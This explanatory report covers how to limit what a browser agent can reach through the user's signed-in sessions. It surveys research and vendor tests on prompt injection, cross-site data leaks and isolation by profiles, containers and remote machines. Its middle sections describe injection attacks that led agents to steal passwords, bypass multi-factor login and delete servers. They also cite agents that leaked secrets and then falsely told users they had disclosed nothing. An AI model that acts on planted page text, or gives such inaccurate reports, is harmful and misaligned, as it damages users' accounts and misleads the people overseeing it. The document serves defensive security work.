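# Limiting what a browser agent can reach: separate profiles, partitioned credentials, read-only views and scoped access

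## What can a browser agent reach when it acts as you?

A browser agent is software that uses a language model to read web pages and to click, type and navigate. The user describes a task in ordinary language and then mostly leaves the agent to carry it out. Vendors offer these agents as browser extensions, complete browsers and services on remote machines. When an agent works in a browser where the user has already signed in to a mailbox, a bank and an employer's systems, it can read and do almost everything on those sites that the user can. This is mostly because of cookies and the rules browsers use to keep sites apart, both of which are older than language models.

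### The agent loop

A browser agent runs in a loop. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a design for confining such agents, describes one round. The program around the model captures the state of the current tab, for instance as a screenshot or as the page's tree of elements (the Document Object Model, or DOM), and passes it to the model. The model picks the next action from a fixed set, such as click, scroll or navigate, and fills in the details, such as an address to open or an element to press. The program executes the action in the browser, and the next round begins with the resulting page. In the setup that *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes, the user gives an instruction once, at the start. Nearly everything the model reads after that comes from web pages.

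A browser agent's actions have no fixed meaning. Meng and colleagues point out that a click may open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. A developer who connects a model to a mail service through an API can leave out the "delete" function, but can't prevent a browser agent from deleting email by removing its ability to click, because it needs that ability to use the browser at all.

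The loop also keeps a running record of the user's instructions, the pages the agent has observed and its responses. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this record the interaction history. The model needs it to keep track of a task with many steps, but it also means that text from a page the agent left ten steps ago is still available when the agent fills in a form somewhere else.

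### Sessions and origins

A web server handles each request largely independently of earlier ones, so a site uses cookies to recognise a user who has already signed in. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011) describes how the server sends the browser a short string, such as the session identifier 31d4d96e407aad42, which the browser returns with its later requests to the site. The server uses the string to look up the stored state for that user. (The IETF's *Protocol Action* notice announces the approval of a successor to this standard, which defines the same two header fields, Cookie and Set-Cookie.) Here, a session means the state by which a site treats a browser's requests as coming from a signed-in user.

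If an agent clicks "Send" in the user's browser, the browser attaches the user's cookie, and the mail site processes the message as the user's own because nothing in the request shows who or what clicked. The agent needs neither the password nor the contents of the cookie. Barth gives two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier, so a browser in daily use may well hold open sessions that its owner has not thought about for days.

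Browsers separate sites from one another by origin, which *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines as the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. Two pages share an origin only if all three match, so the http and https versions of a page have different origins, as do addresses with and without a leading "www". Under the same-origin policy, the browser gives a script access to another page's data only if that page has the same origin as the page running the script. For example, a script on a recipe page cannot read the mailbox open in the next tab. According to the W3C's *Same Origin Policy* page, the policy is meant to let people visit sites they do not trust without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

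The same-origin policy restricts reading from another origin much more than sending to it. A page may generally send requests to other origins because, as Barth notes, a browser that blocked them could not follow links. The policy also doesn't separate content within an origin, so if a webmail site serves all its messages from one origin, the policy doesn't keep one message apart from the rest. A single sign-in can also cover several origins, because a site can set a cookie that the browser returns to all its subdomains.

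People often move data across origins by copying from one tab and pasting into another. Wang and colleagues treat this as an authorised flow because the user performs the transfer and knows about it; the same-origin policy exists to stop automated flows. An agent's transfers share features of both. The agent reads the rendered page and types into the next one much as a person does, so no script requests data from another origin and the browser's check never runs. But no person has looked at the particular transfer. Hossen describes the agent as a channel between origins that the browser otherwise keeps apart. According to the University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, the policy in several current products is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to hostile text.

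### Ambient authority

An agent that uses open sessions has ambient authority, which is power that comes from the environment a program runs in rather than from a grant for the task at hand. Barth applies the term to cookies. The address of a request identifies what to act on, the cookie supplies the permission, and the two can come from different parties.

Security researchers call the resulting failure the confused deputy, after a case that Norm Hardy described and Hossen retells. A compiler had permission to write to a billing file, and it let its caller name the output file. When a caller gave the billing file's name, the compiler overwrote that file using its own permission rather than the caller's. The best-known version on the web is cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site, such as a bank's, and the browser attaches the user's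 cookie. Sites defend themselves by checking that a request came from their own form.

That defence does little against a misled agent because, as Hossen explains, the agent loads the genuine form and submits it, so its request looks no different from the user's. The session supplies the authority, and whatever page the agent is reading supplies the target. The older remedy in computer security is to combine authority and target, so that whoever names an object must also hold the right to it. Cookies instead make the right available to any request the browser sends to the site.

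### Prompt injection and the "lethal trifecta"

A page can direct an agent because language models act on instructions wherever they find them. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the user's request and the page's content end up in one sequence of tokens, so the model cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source. In a prompt injection attack, which exploits this, the model wrongly follows text in a page, message or file as an instruction. Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where the person talking to the model tries to get forbidden output from it. The victim of a prompt injection is the user, and the attacker only has to write something where the agent will read it, without touching the user's computer. An inbox is a nearly ideal place to do this because anyone can send mail to it.

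Such text need not look like an attack. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes task-aligned injections, which pose as help with the user's own task. For example, a fake system note might recommend another site for a more complete analysis. However, an agent would sometimes be wrong to ignore every instruction it finds on a page. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, and finds that the issue depends on another one. The agent does well to read both. According to the paper, this differs from an attack in where the new input came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have trouble establishing where the input came from.

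Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for when prompt injection can lead to data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it can access private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside. The attacker can then plant instructions for the agent to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft, and many protective designs can be read as attempts to do that.

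A browser agent in a signed-in browser has all three parts of the trifecta from the start: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meng and colleagues observe that it needs no tools beyond looking at pages and operating them. The third part is hard to remove. Willison counts anything that can make a web request as a way out, even loading an image, and an agent that opens an address with a stolen code appended has already sent the code. The trifecta covers only data theft, and an injected instruction to buy something or empty a mailbox does damage without any data leaving.

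### Where the agent runs

How much authority an agent inherits from its surroundings depends on the browser it works in. Shapira and colleagues distinguish three deployments, one of them remote, and a variant of the remote deployment that keeps its state between runs.

| Deployment | Sessions at the start of a task | Other access |
|---|---|---|
| Extension in the user's own browser | All that are open in that browser | Tabs and page content; local files, if the extension has permission; camera and microphone on sites where the user allowed them earlier |
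| Clean browser on the user's machine | None, but the agent can sign in during the task | Local files |
| Remote browser | None | No local files |
| Remote browser that keeps its state | Those that the user opened there in earlier runs | No local files |

Their example of the last row was OpenAI's Operator, which let the user sign in to a site inside the remote browser and could preserve the signed-in state for later tasks.

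The scheme dates from June 2025 and has no separate category for browsers with a built-in agent, such as Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas or the open-source BrowserOS. Wang and colleagues describe these as ordinary browsers with an assistant in a side panel, where the user and agent can both work on the same pages. In terms of session access, they belong with the extension unless the vendor separates the agent's sessions from the user's. *Agentic Browser Security*, Brave's analysis of an attack on Comet, describes an assistant with the user's full privileges across every authenticated session, including bank accounts and corporate systems.

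A clean or remote browser offers some protection because it starts with less access. But the "none" in the table applies only until the task needs an account. Once the agent has signed in to the mailbox, it has a session for the whole mailbox, wherever the browser runs.

### An example task

Here, a persona is one of a user's identities on the web, with its accounts, login state, saved data and history. The term does not refer to the character an AI model adopts. For example, a user might have a work persona with company mail and an expense system, and a private persona with a private mailbox, a bank account and an online shop account with a saved card. The user is logged in to all five accounts in one browser and gives the agent this task: "Find the laptop model my manager approved by mail, order it from the shop for under $900, and file the receipt." Filing the receipt means entering it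 in the expense system.

Christodorescu and colleagues show how to write down what a task needs. For the instruction to comment on GitLab issue 745, they allow the agent to open that issue and write in its comment box, and give it nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. The same exercise for the laptop looks like this:

| Account | What the task needs | What an unrestricted agent could reach |
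|---|---|---|
| Company mail (work) | Find and read the manager's approval | Every message, to read, forward or delete; new mail in the user's name |
| Expense system (work) | Enter one claim with one receipt | Earlier claims; false or altered new ones |
| Shop (private) | Find the model, place one order under $900 with the saved card, fetch the receipt | Order history and home address; any purchase the card will cover, sent to any address |
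| Private mail (private) | Nothing, unless the shop sends the receipt only by mail | Every message, including links that reset the passwords of other accounts |
| Bank (private) | Nothing | Balances and statements; payments, where the bank asks for no second confirmation |

The right-hand column lists far more than the middle one, and the user sees none of it while the task runs smoothly. All three parts of the trifecta are also present. The agent can reach private data in five accounts. It has to search an inbox that strangers can write to and read a shop page that may include strangers' reviews. It can also send mail, fill in forms and open web addresses.

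The user has asked for two transfers between work and private life. The laptop model has to go from the company mailbox to the shop, and the receipt has to go from the shop to the expense system. Blocking all transfers between the two would therefore break this task. Google notes in a post on Chrome's security that agents inherently have to work across sites, and gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Even the transfers the user wants need some care. The receipt probably shows the user's home address and part of the card number, and the email approving the laptop may discuss budgets that the shop has no reason to see.

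Whoever limits this agent has to decide four things. The first is which sessions it gets, since it needs accounts from both personas but not the bank. The second is which data it may see inside an account, since it needs only one message out of thousands. The third is which actions it may take, since a click can read a message, delete it or place an order. The last is where the data may go afterwards. The model name should go to the shop and the receipt to the expense system, and the rest of the mailbox should not go anywhere.

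## How often do agents cross the boundaries between sites?

Several widely used browsers don't apply the same-origin policy to their agents as strictly as they apply it to scripts. If they did, the user with the laptop task would have some protection by default, because text from the company mailbox would stay there until the user moved it. The evidence on these browsers varies in strength. In some tests, researchers carried out an attack on a real product, so it worked at least once. In others, they found only a precondition: the agent has the access an attack would need, but the attacker still has to get a prompt injection past the model. A few studies measured rates over many runs, and those rates hold for the pages and tasks tested.

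### What seven browsers let their agents read

Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington compared seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They put test pages on two domains and manually asked each agent what it could see. Some pages contained a frame, which displays a page from another site inside the outer page. Many sites show advertisements in frames, and the same-origin policy stops the outer page and the frame from reading each other's content.

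| Browser | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Reads a masked password | Types into pages for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, in its logged-in state | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | No | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
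| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Two of the agents could report the characters in a masked password, which the page shows as dots, so they were doing more than looking at the screen. Claude for Chrome said it had read the page's DOM. All the agents saw pages as the signed-in user sees them, although Atlas in Agent Mode first had to be switched to its logged-in state.

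The researchers fully demonstrated data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode, where an outer page obtained the contents of a frame from another site, and a frame obtained the contents of the page around it. The second attack is more worrying in practice because existing protections limit the first. Sites with private data often block other sites from framing them, and browsers restrict the cookies they send to such frames. Neither protection helps when a mail site displays a hostile advertisement in a frame on its own page.

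The agents in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for leaking data between sites: they could read a frame from another site and type what they found into a page. When the researchers asked each agent to do whatever the page instructed, Atlas complied and these three refused. The researchers did not look for a stronger injection, so the refusals show only that a naive attempt failed. They found the same preconditions for forging actions, where one site gets the agent to submit a form on another.

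It is also hard to tell from such tests whether an agent cannot do something or declines to. Firefox AI Mode sends the model only the text of the outer page, so text inside a frame cannot reach the model. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included framed text in its summaries in early trials but later stopped, which suggests that the limit was in the model's behaviour. An attacker may be able to bypass a limit like that with prompting.

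Claude for Chrome can run its own scripts inside any page or frame, which the other agents could not do. The researchers used this ability to change a frame from another site, but they asked the agent to do it themselves and had no working injection. On their University of Washington project page, they caution users particularly against Claude for Chrome, although the product they exploited was Atlas.

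Some agents also carried information between sites through their saved chats. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list all the animals that a fictional Alice liked, collected from pages the researchers had visited earlier. A false statement on a hostile page can enter the same memory without prompt injection. Roesner suggested in a University of Washington news release that agents mix up origins in this way because they revise and compress what they remember.

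### How often a planted instruction moves data

Wang and colleagues measured how often this kind of attack succeeds. Their benchmark, SOPBench (June 2026), gives the agent two tasks in a row. On the first site, the source, the agent handles some of the user's private data. On the second, the sink, it does something ordinary such as replying to a comment, but an attacker has planted an instruction there to write the private data into the page. Wang and colleagues call a successful attack a proactive violation, in contrast to a passive one, which happens without an attacker. They count an attack as successful only if the text in the sink exactly matches the data the attacker wanted, so the rates leave out partial leaks.

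The ten categories of source include banking, email, HR portals and pharmacies. The five sinks imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. The researchers tested five browsers, using six models in total. The two commercial browsers, Comet and Atlas, needed a person to operate them, so each of the 50 combinations of source and sink got only three runs per model. In total, Atlas with GPT-5.5 had 99 violations in 150 runs. Comet had 92 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in 150 runs. Three runs are too few to compare individual combinations, but the totals leave little doubt that the attack often works.

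Atlas leaked data far more often on Google Forms (29 of 30 runs) than on GitHub (12 of 30). This may be because an attacker can own a whole form but can only post in one part of a GitHub page. Forms also normally ask for information, so an extra request looks less out of place.

For the open-source BrowserOS, the researchers could automate the test and make 100 runs per combination. With GPT-5.4 as its model, the rate ranged from 0.03 to 0.42 on Reddit, depending on the source, and from 0.81 to 1.00 on Google Forms. They then had another model repeatedly rewrite the planted text, keeping the versions that worked best, and the Reddit rates rose to between 0.31 and 0.73. A browser that resists a handwritten injection may therefore do much worse against a persistent attacker. The researchers tested Comet and Atlas only with handwritten injections.

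Newer browsers did somewhat better than older research agents. With GPT-5.4-mini, the older agent SeeAct had rates above 0.8 in 32 of the 50 combinations, while BrowserOS had them in 21. Wang and colleagues think that safety measures may explain the difference, such as the standing warning about prompt injection that BrowserOS gives its model.

The researchers used a language model to generate most of their pages, but they also ran BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages, where the rates were between 0.40 and 1.00. A more serious limit is that in every run the attacker had already reached the page, and the agent had just handled the data the attacker wanted. In the laptop task, the equivalent would be a shop review with an instruction targeting the company mail the agent had read a few minutes earlier. Most shop pages presumably contain no such instruction. The rates apply to pages that do,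 so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session.

Screening pages for planted instructions would help if it worked reliably. Wang and colleagues tried five detectors on 100 contaminated and 100 clean pages for each type of sink. The detector WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones. Others raised fewer false alarms and missed many more attacks. (The researchers also published a defence, SOPGuard, which labels data by origin and asks the user before it crosses.)

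In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's security depends on the harness, the program around the model. They ran several models in several harnesses and paired each attack with a harmless task that needs the same steps. They counted a failed attack as a defence only if the agent could complete the harmless task, because otherwise an agent unable to perform the steps would look secure. Attacks succeeded 32.55% of the time on the open-source harnesses and less often on the commercial systems.

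That figure is not comparable with SOPBench's, because it covers harmful requests from users as well as pages with deceptive designs, and does not count transfers between sites separately. The more useful finding is that the harness and the model each had a significant effect on security, as did their combination. A vendor can therefore make an agent safer or less safe without changing the model.

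### Leaks without an attacker

The passive violations in SOPBench come from frames. A sink page contains a frame from a source site, and the user asks the agent to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box. If the agent includes the frame's contents, it gives private data to the sink site. BrowserOS did this in every run with all three of its models, a rate of 1.00. Wang and colleagues stress that this rate is specific to this arrangement. They saw no violations when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained planted text. Frames with private contents are also uncommon on today's web, so the result is little help in estimating how often a user will encounter one.

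An agent that moves from one site to another can leak private information through its choices, even if it writes nothing private. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 9,760 sessions with six models. In one scenario, the agent looks up the user's role in a trade union and then registers the user for an event on another site. The event site offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or through none. The user has told the agent not to share personal details with any website. Agents that had read the membership record picked the union in 90.3% of sessions, and the event site's log recorded the choice.

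Across all 20 scenarios, agents revealed the secret in 61.1% of sessions. No page contained hostile text, and the browser enforced the same-origin policy throughout. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent noted in its memory that it must not share the secret, yet it still revealed it in 56.7% of those. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final answer falsely told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

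An agent could also pick the revealing option by chance or out of habit, so Shahriar and colleagues tested the same second pages on agents that had never seen the secret. They also made sure that a neutral option always completed the task. Some of the revealing options were arguably more helpful, such as a collection of resources for the user's own profession, and in those cases the agent had to weigh helpfulness against an instruction from the start of the session. Similarly, in the laptop task, an agent that had just used the company mailbox might choose a discount for the employer's staff and so reveal to the shop where the user works.

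### Attacks on real products

Security firms have mostly looked for the worst an attacker could do. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, describes attacks on several agentic browsers. The firm doesn't name the browsers because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

Trail of Bits divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones: the agent's chat, the servers that run the model, the individual sites, and the rest of the internet. Its researchers built attacks by combining movements between these zones. In the cross-site attack, hostile text entered the chat and led the agent to fetch data from a service where the user was signed in and send it out. Lists of permitted sites did not prevent this, because the researchers could hide the data in requests the lists allowed.

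They also showed the reverse movement, from the chat into a site. When the user asked for a summary of a hostile page, the agent silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. Trail of Bits calls this session confusion. The user may then enter private information, believing the account is theirs. If this happened at the shop in the laptop task, the user's home address and card number could end up in the attacker's account.

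The security firm LayerX got agents to copy sensitive data from another page by presenting the theft as part of a game. According to Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026), all six tools LayerX tested gave up the data: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's extension for Chrome.

Zenity, another security firm, presented attacks on five browsers at the Black Hat conference on August 5, 2026. The attackers planted text in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts, and CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that the attacks did not need a single click from the user. SC Media lists what they achieved:

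- In Comet, the agent took over the user's 1Password account, including its stored passwords and recovery key. Comet could also read and write local files, which let the researchers take control of the whole computer.
- With Claude's extension, the agent sent phishing emails and added files to the user's Google Drive. It also got past multi-factor login by waiting for the one-time code to arrive by email.
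- In Atlas, the agent changed a cheap Amazon order into an Xbox and made private code repositories public.
- In Edge, Copilot opened a site that ran malware.
- In Chrome, Gemini deleted the user's rented servers at Amazon Web Services.

In the laptop task, emailed login codes join password-reset links as a reason to keep the agent out of the private mailbox.

Chrome did best of the five products. The researchers could not get Gemini to access local files, and they had trouble making it open a hostile address, though they eventually succeeded. Given the deleted servers, this result is good only relative to the other products. The difference still suggests that design matters, because the researchers had the same aims for all five. We can't tell from demonstrations like these how often an attack would succeed, since the researchers could keep trying until one worked.

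Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury thinks ordinary patches don't address the cause. His *PleaseFix* (2026) names a boundary that each vendor gave up: the same-origin policy in Atlas, the separation from the user's files in Comet, and the limits on scripts in Claude's extension. Gemini and Edge gained access to services running on the user's machine. He regards these as design choices that leave the model's safety training as the main protection.

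### Missing browser protections

An agent also depends on its underlying browser for protection against fake sites and tracking. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, compared eight agents with the ordinary browsers they build on and counted only the risks that the agent added. They found 30 problems across 15 kinds of measurement, with at least two in every product. The total needs careful interpretation, because seven of the 30 are just that the product sends page contents to a model on someone else's servers. They found no problems in five of the measurements, including the one that checked whether connections were upgraded to encrypted ones.

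Six of the eight agents showed no warning for a test page on Google's list of phishing and malware sites. An agent looking for the laptop could therefore open a fake shop that the user's normal browser would have flagged. Browser Use, an open-source agent, showed a warning about an untrusted security certificate, but its model clicked through it to finish the task.

Two products weakened the separation between sites directly. Modern browsers partition storage, which means that an advertising company embedded in two sites gets a separate set of cookies in each and can't easily recognise the same visitor. Amazon's Nova Act and Browser Use partitioned less of this storage than Chrome does. (The study also found that some agents accept all cookies when a consent banner asks.)

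Ukani and colleagues also gave the agents details about a fictional user and sent them to find the price of shoes on a site that asked for some of those details. Claude Computer Use and Browserbase's Director gave the site her email address, login credentials, sexual orientation and race, even when the price was visible without them. Director also entered her credit card number. Claude for Chrome disclosed only her age and postcode, and only when the site withheld the price until it got them. The site asked for the details through an ordinary form, without any injection.

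### What the vendors fixed

The same vendor often fixed one report and turned down another.

| Vendor | University of Washington: access across sites | LayerX: theft through a game | Zenity: attacks at Black Hat | Ukani and colleagues: browser privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Declined the report | Fixed Atlas | Did not patch everything | Dismissed the missing phishing warning |
| Anthropic | Did not reply | Tried a fix, which LayerX says failed | Did not patch everything | Asked for more information |
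| Perplexity | Declined the report | Closed the report without a fix | Fixed the local-file flaw, but not everything | Fixed the missing phishing warning |
| Google | Discussed the findings | Outside the test | Patched everything | Gave the missing phishing warning its second-highest priority |
| Microsoft | Discussed the findings | Outside the test | Did not patch everything | Outside the test |

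OpenAI rejected the University of Washington report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. By that standard, a vendor need not act on a flaw that is only a precondition for an attack. The researchers would reply that new injections appear regularly. Brave also discussed the findings with the researchers, while Firefox did not respond. According to SC Media, the vendors Zenity tested other than Google said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, did not consider them worth fixing or already knew about them.

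OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, which it released on October 21, 2025 (Axios, *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas*, 2025). OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives July 9, 2026 as the planned announcement date and August 9 as the day Atlas would stop working. The company moved the agent's functions to its ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The app's built-in browser supports multiple tabs and is getting a password manager and autofill (Android Authority, 2026).

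The Atlas results therefore describe a discontinued product and may not apply to its replacements, although these also need access to the user's accounts to be useful.

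## Should the agent have a browser profile of its own?

Some vendors run the agent in a container, an isolated browsing environment with its own cookies and storage. An agent in an empty container can't use the sessions in the user's everyday browser, even if a prompt injection has completely taken over the model, because the container doesn't hold those cookies. The first login adds a session to the container, so the user's protection depends on what the container separates, how logins get into it and what the agent remembers after leaving it.

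### From a tab to a remote machine

Containers differ a great deal in strength. The table runs from the weakest arrangement to the strongest, although individual products vary.

| Where the agent works | What the agent has to itself | What it shares with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Tab in the user's profile | Nothing | Cookies, storage, history, extensions and network address; in some products also files and saved passwords |
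| Logged-out mode | Cookies, and therefore sign-ins | Browser program, computer and network address |
| Temporary browser context | Cookies and site storage, until the context closes | Browser process, computer and network address |
| Separate profile | Cookies, storage, history, saved passwords and extensions | Operating-system account with its files; network address |
| Separate operating-system account | The same, plus its own files and desktop | Shared folders, programs installed for everyone and usually the network address |
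| Remote machine | The same, plus its own network address | Whatever the user signs in to or uploads there |

OpenAI currently offers both ends of this range. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an agent that works in the user's own Chrome profile on sites such as Gmail, Salesforce and a company's internal tools. For public pages, OpenAI recommends the browser inside its desktop app, which keeps its own state. However, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* notes that ChatGPT may suggest Chrome when the extension can use an existing session there. Working in the user's own profile is the weakest arrangement but also the most convenient, because the user is already signed in.

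The logged-out mode belonged to ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that OpenAI has withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent in this mode used no existing cookies and logged in to an account only with the user's specific approval. In logged-in mode, it could use every site where the user had a session. For the laptop task, the agent would start with access to all five accounts in logged-in mode and none in logged-out mode. In both modes, according to the launch notes that Willison quotes, it could not use saved passwords or autofill data, or access other programs' files.

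A temporary context is a partition inside a running browser, much like an incognito window, with its own cookies and storage. Programs create one through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface that most browser automation tools use. *When your user is an AI agent*, a personal post by a developer of Google's Chrome DevTools for Agents, explains that the team added contexts to that tool for testing, for example to sign in to a chat application as two people at once. The developer does not consider contexts a security boundary, because any program connected to the browser through the protocol can list the tabs in all contexts and attach to them. Contexts do keep a website in one context from reading the cookies of another. A context also confines the agent if the surrounding software lets it only click and type in that context, but not if the agent has the raw protocol connection.

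Firefox containers apply the same idea to a person's everyday tabs. A user can open work mail in one container and private mail in another, each with its own cookies, site storage and cache. The containers last from day to day, but they share the profile's history, bookmarks, saved passwords and extensions. Brave added a similar feature, which isolates cookies and storage by tab, in desktop version 1.92, according to Futurum's *Brave’s Browser Containers Raise the Bar for Privacy and Workflow Flexibility*. An agent that can switch freely among such tabs can use the accounts signed in to any of them.

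### Profiles and the files beneath them

*Multiple Chrome Users*, an early design document from the Chromium Projects, gives each profile its own windows, bookmarks, extensions, passwords and preferences. Under this design, users can't drag a tab from one profile's window to another's. The document also warns against expecting special privacy between profiles, because they all belong to one operating-system account. It is old and some details may have changed, but the warning matters more now that agents can run commands. *When your user is an AI agent* points out that a coding agent with a terminal could open Chrome's cookie file directly. A separate profile is therefore a much stronger limit on an agent that only operates web pages than on one that can also read the disk.

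Brave's AI browsing feature, which lets its assistant Leo act on web pages, uses a separate profile. When the user turns the feature on, the browser creates a new, empty profile, which Brave says shares no cookies, logged-in state or caches with the regular one. The agent also can't open the browser's settings, unencrypted pages or sites that Google's Safe Browsing list flags. The feature has been available in all of Brave's release channels since May 2026, though still behind an experimental switch. Most of Brave's example uses, such as comparing products across shops and finding promo codes, don't need an account. In the laptop task, this agent could start looking for laptops at once but couldn't read the manager's approval.

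Chrome also pushes automation towards a separate profile by restricting remote debugging. The DevTools Protocol has no password, so if the user starts Chrome with a remote debugging port, any program on the computer can connect to it and collect every cookie. Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, reports that thieves used this method more after Google strengthened the encryption of Chrome's cookies. Since version 136, Chrome has therefore ignored the two remote debugging switches when they apply to its default data directory. Developers have to specify another directory, which has a different encryption key. Help pages such as JetBrains' *Javascript Debugger* still cite this rule to explain why a debugging session opens a Chrome window without the programmer's extensions.

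Since Chrome 144, an agent can again connect to the user's running browser, including the default profile, if the user has first enabled this on a special page. The user must approve each connection, and Chrome displays a banner while it lasts. The approval ends when the connection closes or the browser restarts. Users have asked for approvals that persist, but the Chrome team has not yet found a simple way to store an approval without letting other programs on the computer exploit it. The user approves only the connection itself, and once they click "Allow", the agent can reach everything in the profile.

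### Separate accounts and separate computers

An operating system can keep an agent away from the user's files by giving it its own account. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes this design for Windows. The agent works in a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user continues working in theirs. The feature is a preview and is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, it is enabled for everyone who uses the computer.

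The separation has deliberate gaps. An agent can request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In later preview builds, Windows prompts the user first. The user can set a permanent answer for each agent, but it applies to all six folders together. The agent can also open programs installed for all users and folders that every account on the machine can read. If the user saves bank statements in Downloads, an agent with access to that folder can read them without being logged in to the bank.

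Microsoft has since built agent accounts into a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says that the system's session isolation separates the desktop, clipboard and input devices, and that Windows records the agent's activity under the agent's own identity. In June 2026, the project's code repository still carried a warning against treating any of its container profiles as a security boundary, Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft recasts Windows as a platform* (2026) reported. According to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026), Microsoft made the system generally available on October 7 but postponed the company-wide identity controls that distinguish an agent's activity from an employee's.

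Even complete records of this kind cover only activity on the computer itself. If the agent signs in to the company mailbox from its own Windows account, Windows can attribute the activity to the agent, but on the mail server it looks like an ordinary session by the employee. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, though the company suspects the answer may be a blend.

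Running the agent on a remote machine keeps it off the user's computer. The cloud browser described in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* runs on OpenAI's computers and takes no tabs, history, passwords, cookies or extensions from the user's browser. Microsoft sells companies a similar service, Windows 365 for Agents, in which each agent works on a disposable cloud PC. A remote machine protects the user's files best, and the operator can discard it after an attack. But discarding it doesn't undo what the agent did in an account, and the user's sessions are now on someone else's computer.

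Strong isolation can also hide the agent from the people who are supposed to watch it. Anthropic ran its Cowork product in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and corporate security teams couldn't see inside it with their monitoring software. Anthropic now lets administrators export the event logs, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### How the logins get in

A user can sign in afresh inside the container. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that OpenAI's cloud browser has allowed this since August 25, 2026. The user types the password into a form that the model can't see and completes any second step, such as entering a texted code. The agent then continues in the new session. This takes effort, but it lets the user decide separately whether to give the agent access to each account.

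A decision to sign in lasts longer than the task. OpenAI keeps the session for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* warns that anything the user signs in to stays available to Claude in future sessions on that computer. A browser profile that starts empty can therefore hold sign-ins to most of the user's accounts after a month of varied tasks. The agent might order the laptop in a browser where the user signed in to their bank for another task three weeks earlier.

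Copying cookies from the user's own browser saves the user from logging in again in the agent's profile. Anthropic's built-in browser offers to do this and lets the user choose which sites to include. Every site is selected by default, so a user who accepts the defaults gives the agent all the listed sessions. Anthropic labels banking, email and sign-in providers and lists them first, which makes them easier to deselect. On Windows, the import works only from Firefox. Anthropic gives no reason, but a plausible one is Chrome's stronger cookie encryption, which is meant to stop other programs from reading its cookies.

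Other tools copy a whole profile. The command-line program described in agent-browser's *Sessions* can duplicate the user's Chrome profile in a temporary directory, start Chrome there with all the existing logins and delete the copy afterwards. The documentation calls the copy a read-only snapshot, and the original profile does stay unchanged, but the agent can still change the user's accounts. If it deletes an email in the copied session, the email is gone from the real mailbox. The program can also save login state to a file. Unless the user sets an encryption key, the file holds the session tokens in plain text, and anyone who gets it may be able to use the sessions.

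Device-bound sessions limit how long session cookies copied into the agent's container will work. A normal session cookie works for whoever presents it. In a device-bound session, the browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys at login and keeps the private key where other software can't extract it, ideally in the computer's security chip. The site issues short-lived cookies and renews them only after the browser signs a fresh challenge with that key. The agent's container can use a copied cookie until it expires, perhaps after a few minutes, but can't renew it. Google designed its version, Device Bound Session Credentials, to counter cookie theft, but the site can't distinguish a thief's copy from one the user made for an agent. Where sites adopt such sessions, the agent will need a fresh login or access to the original browser.

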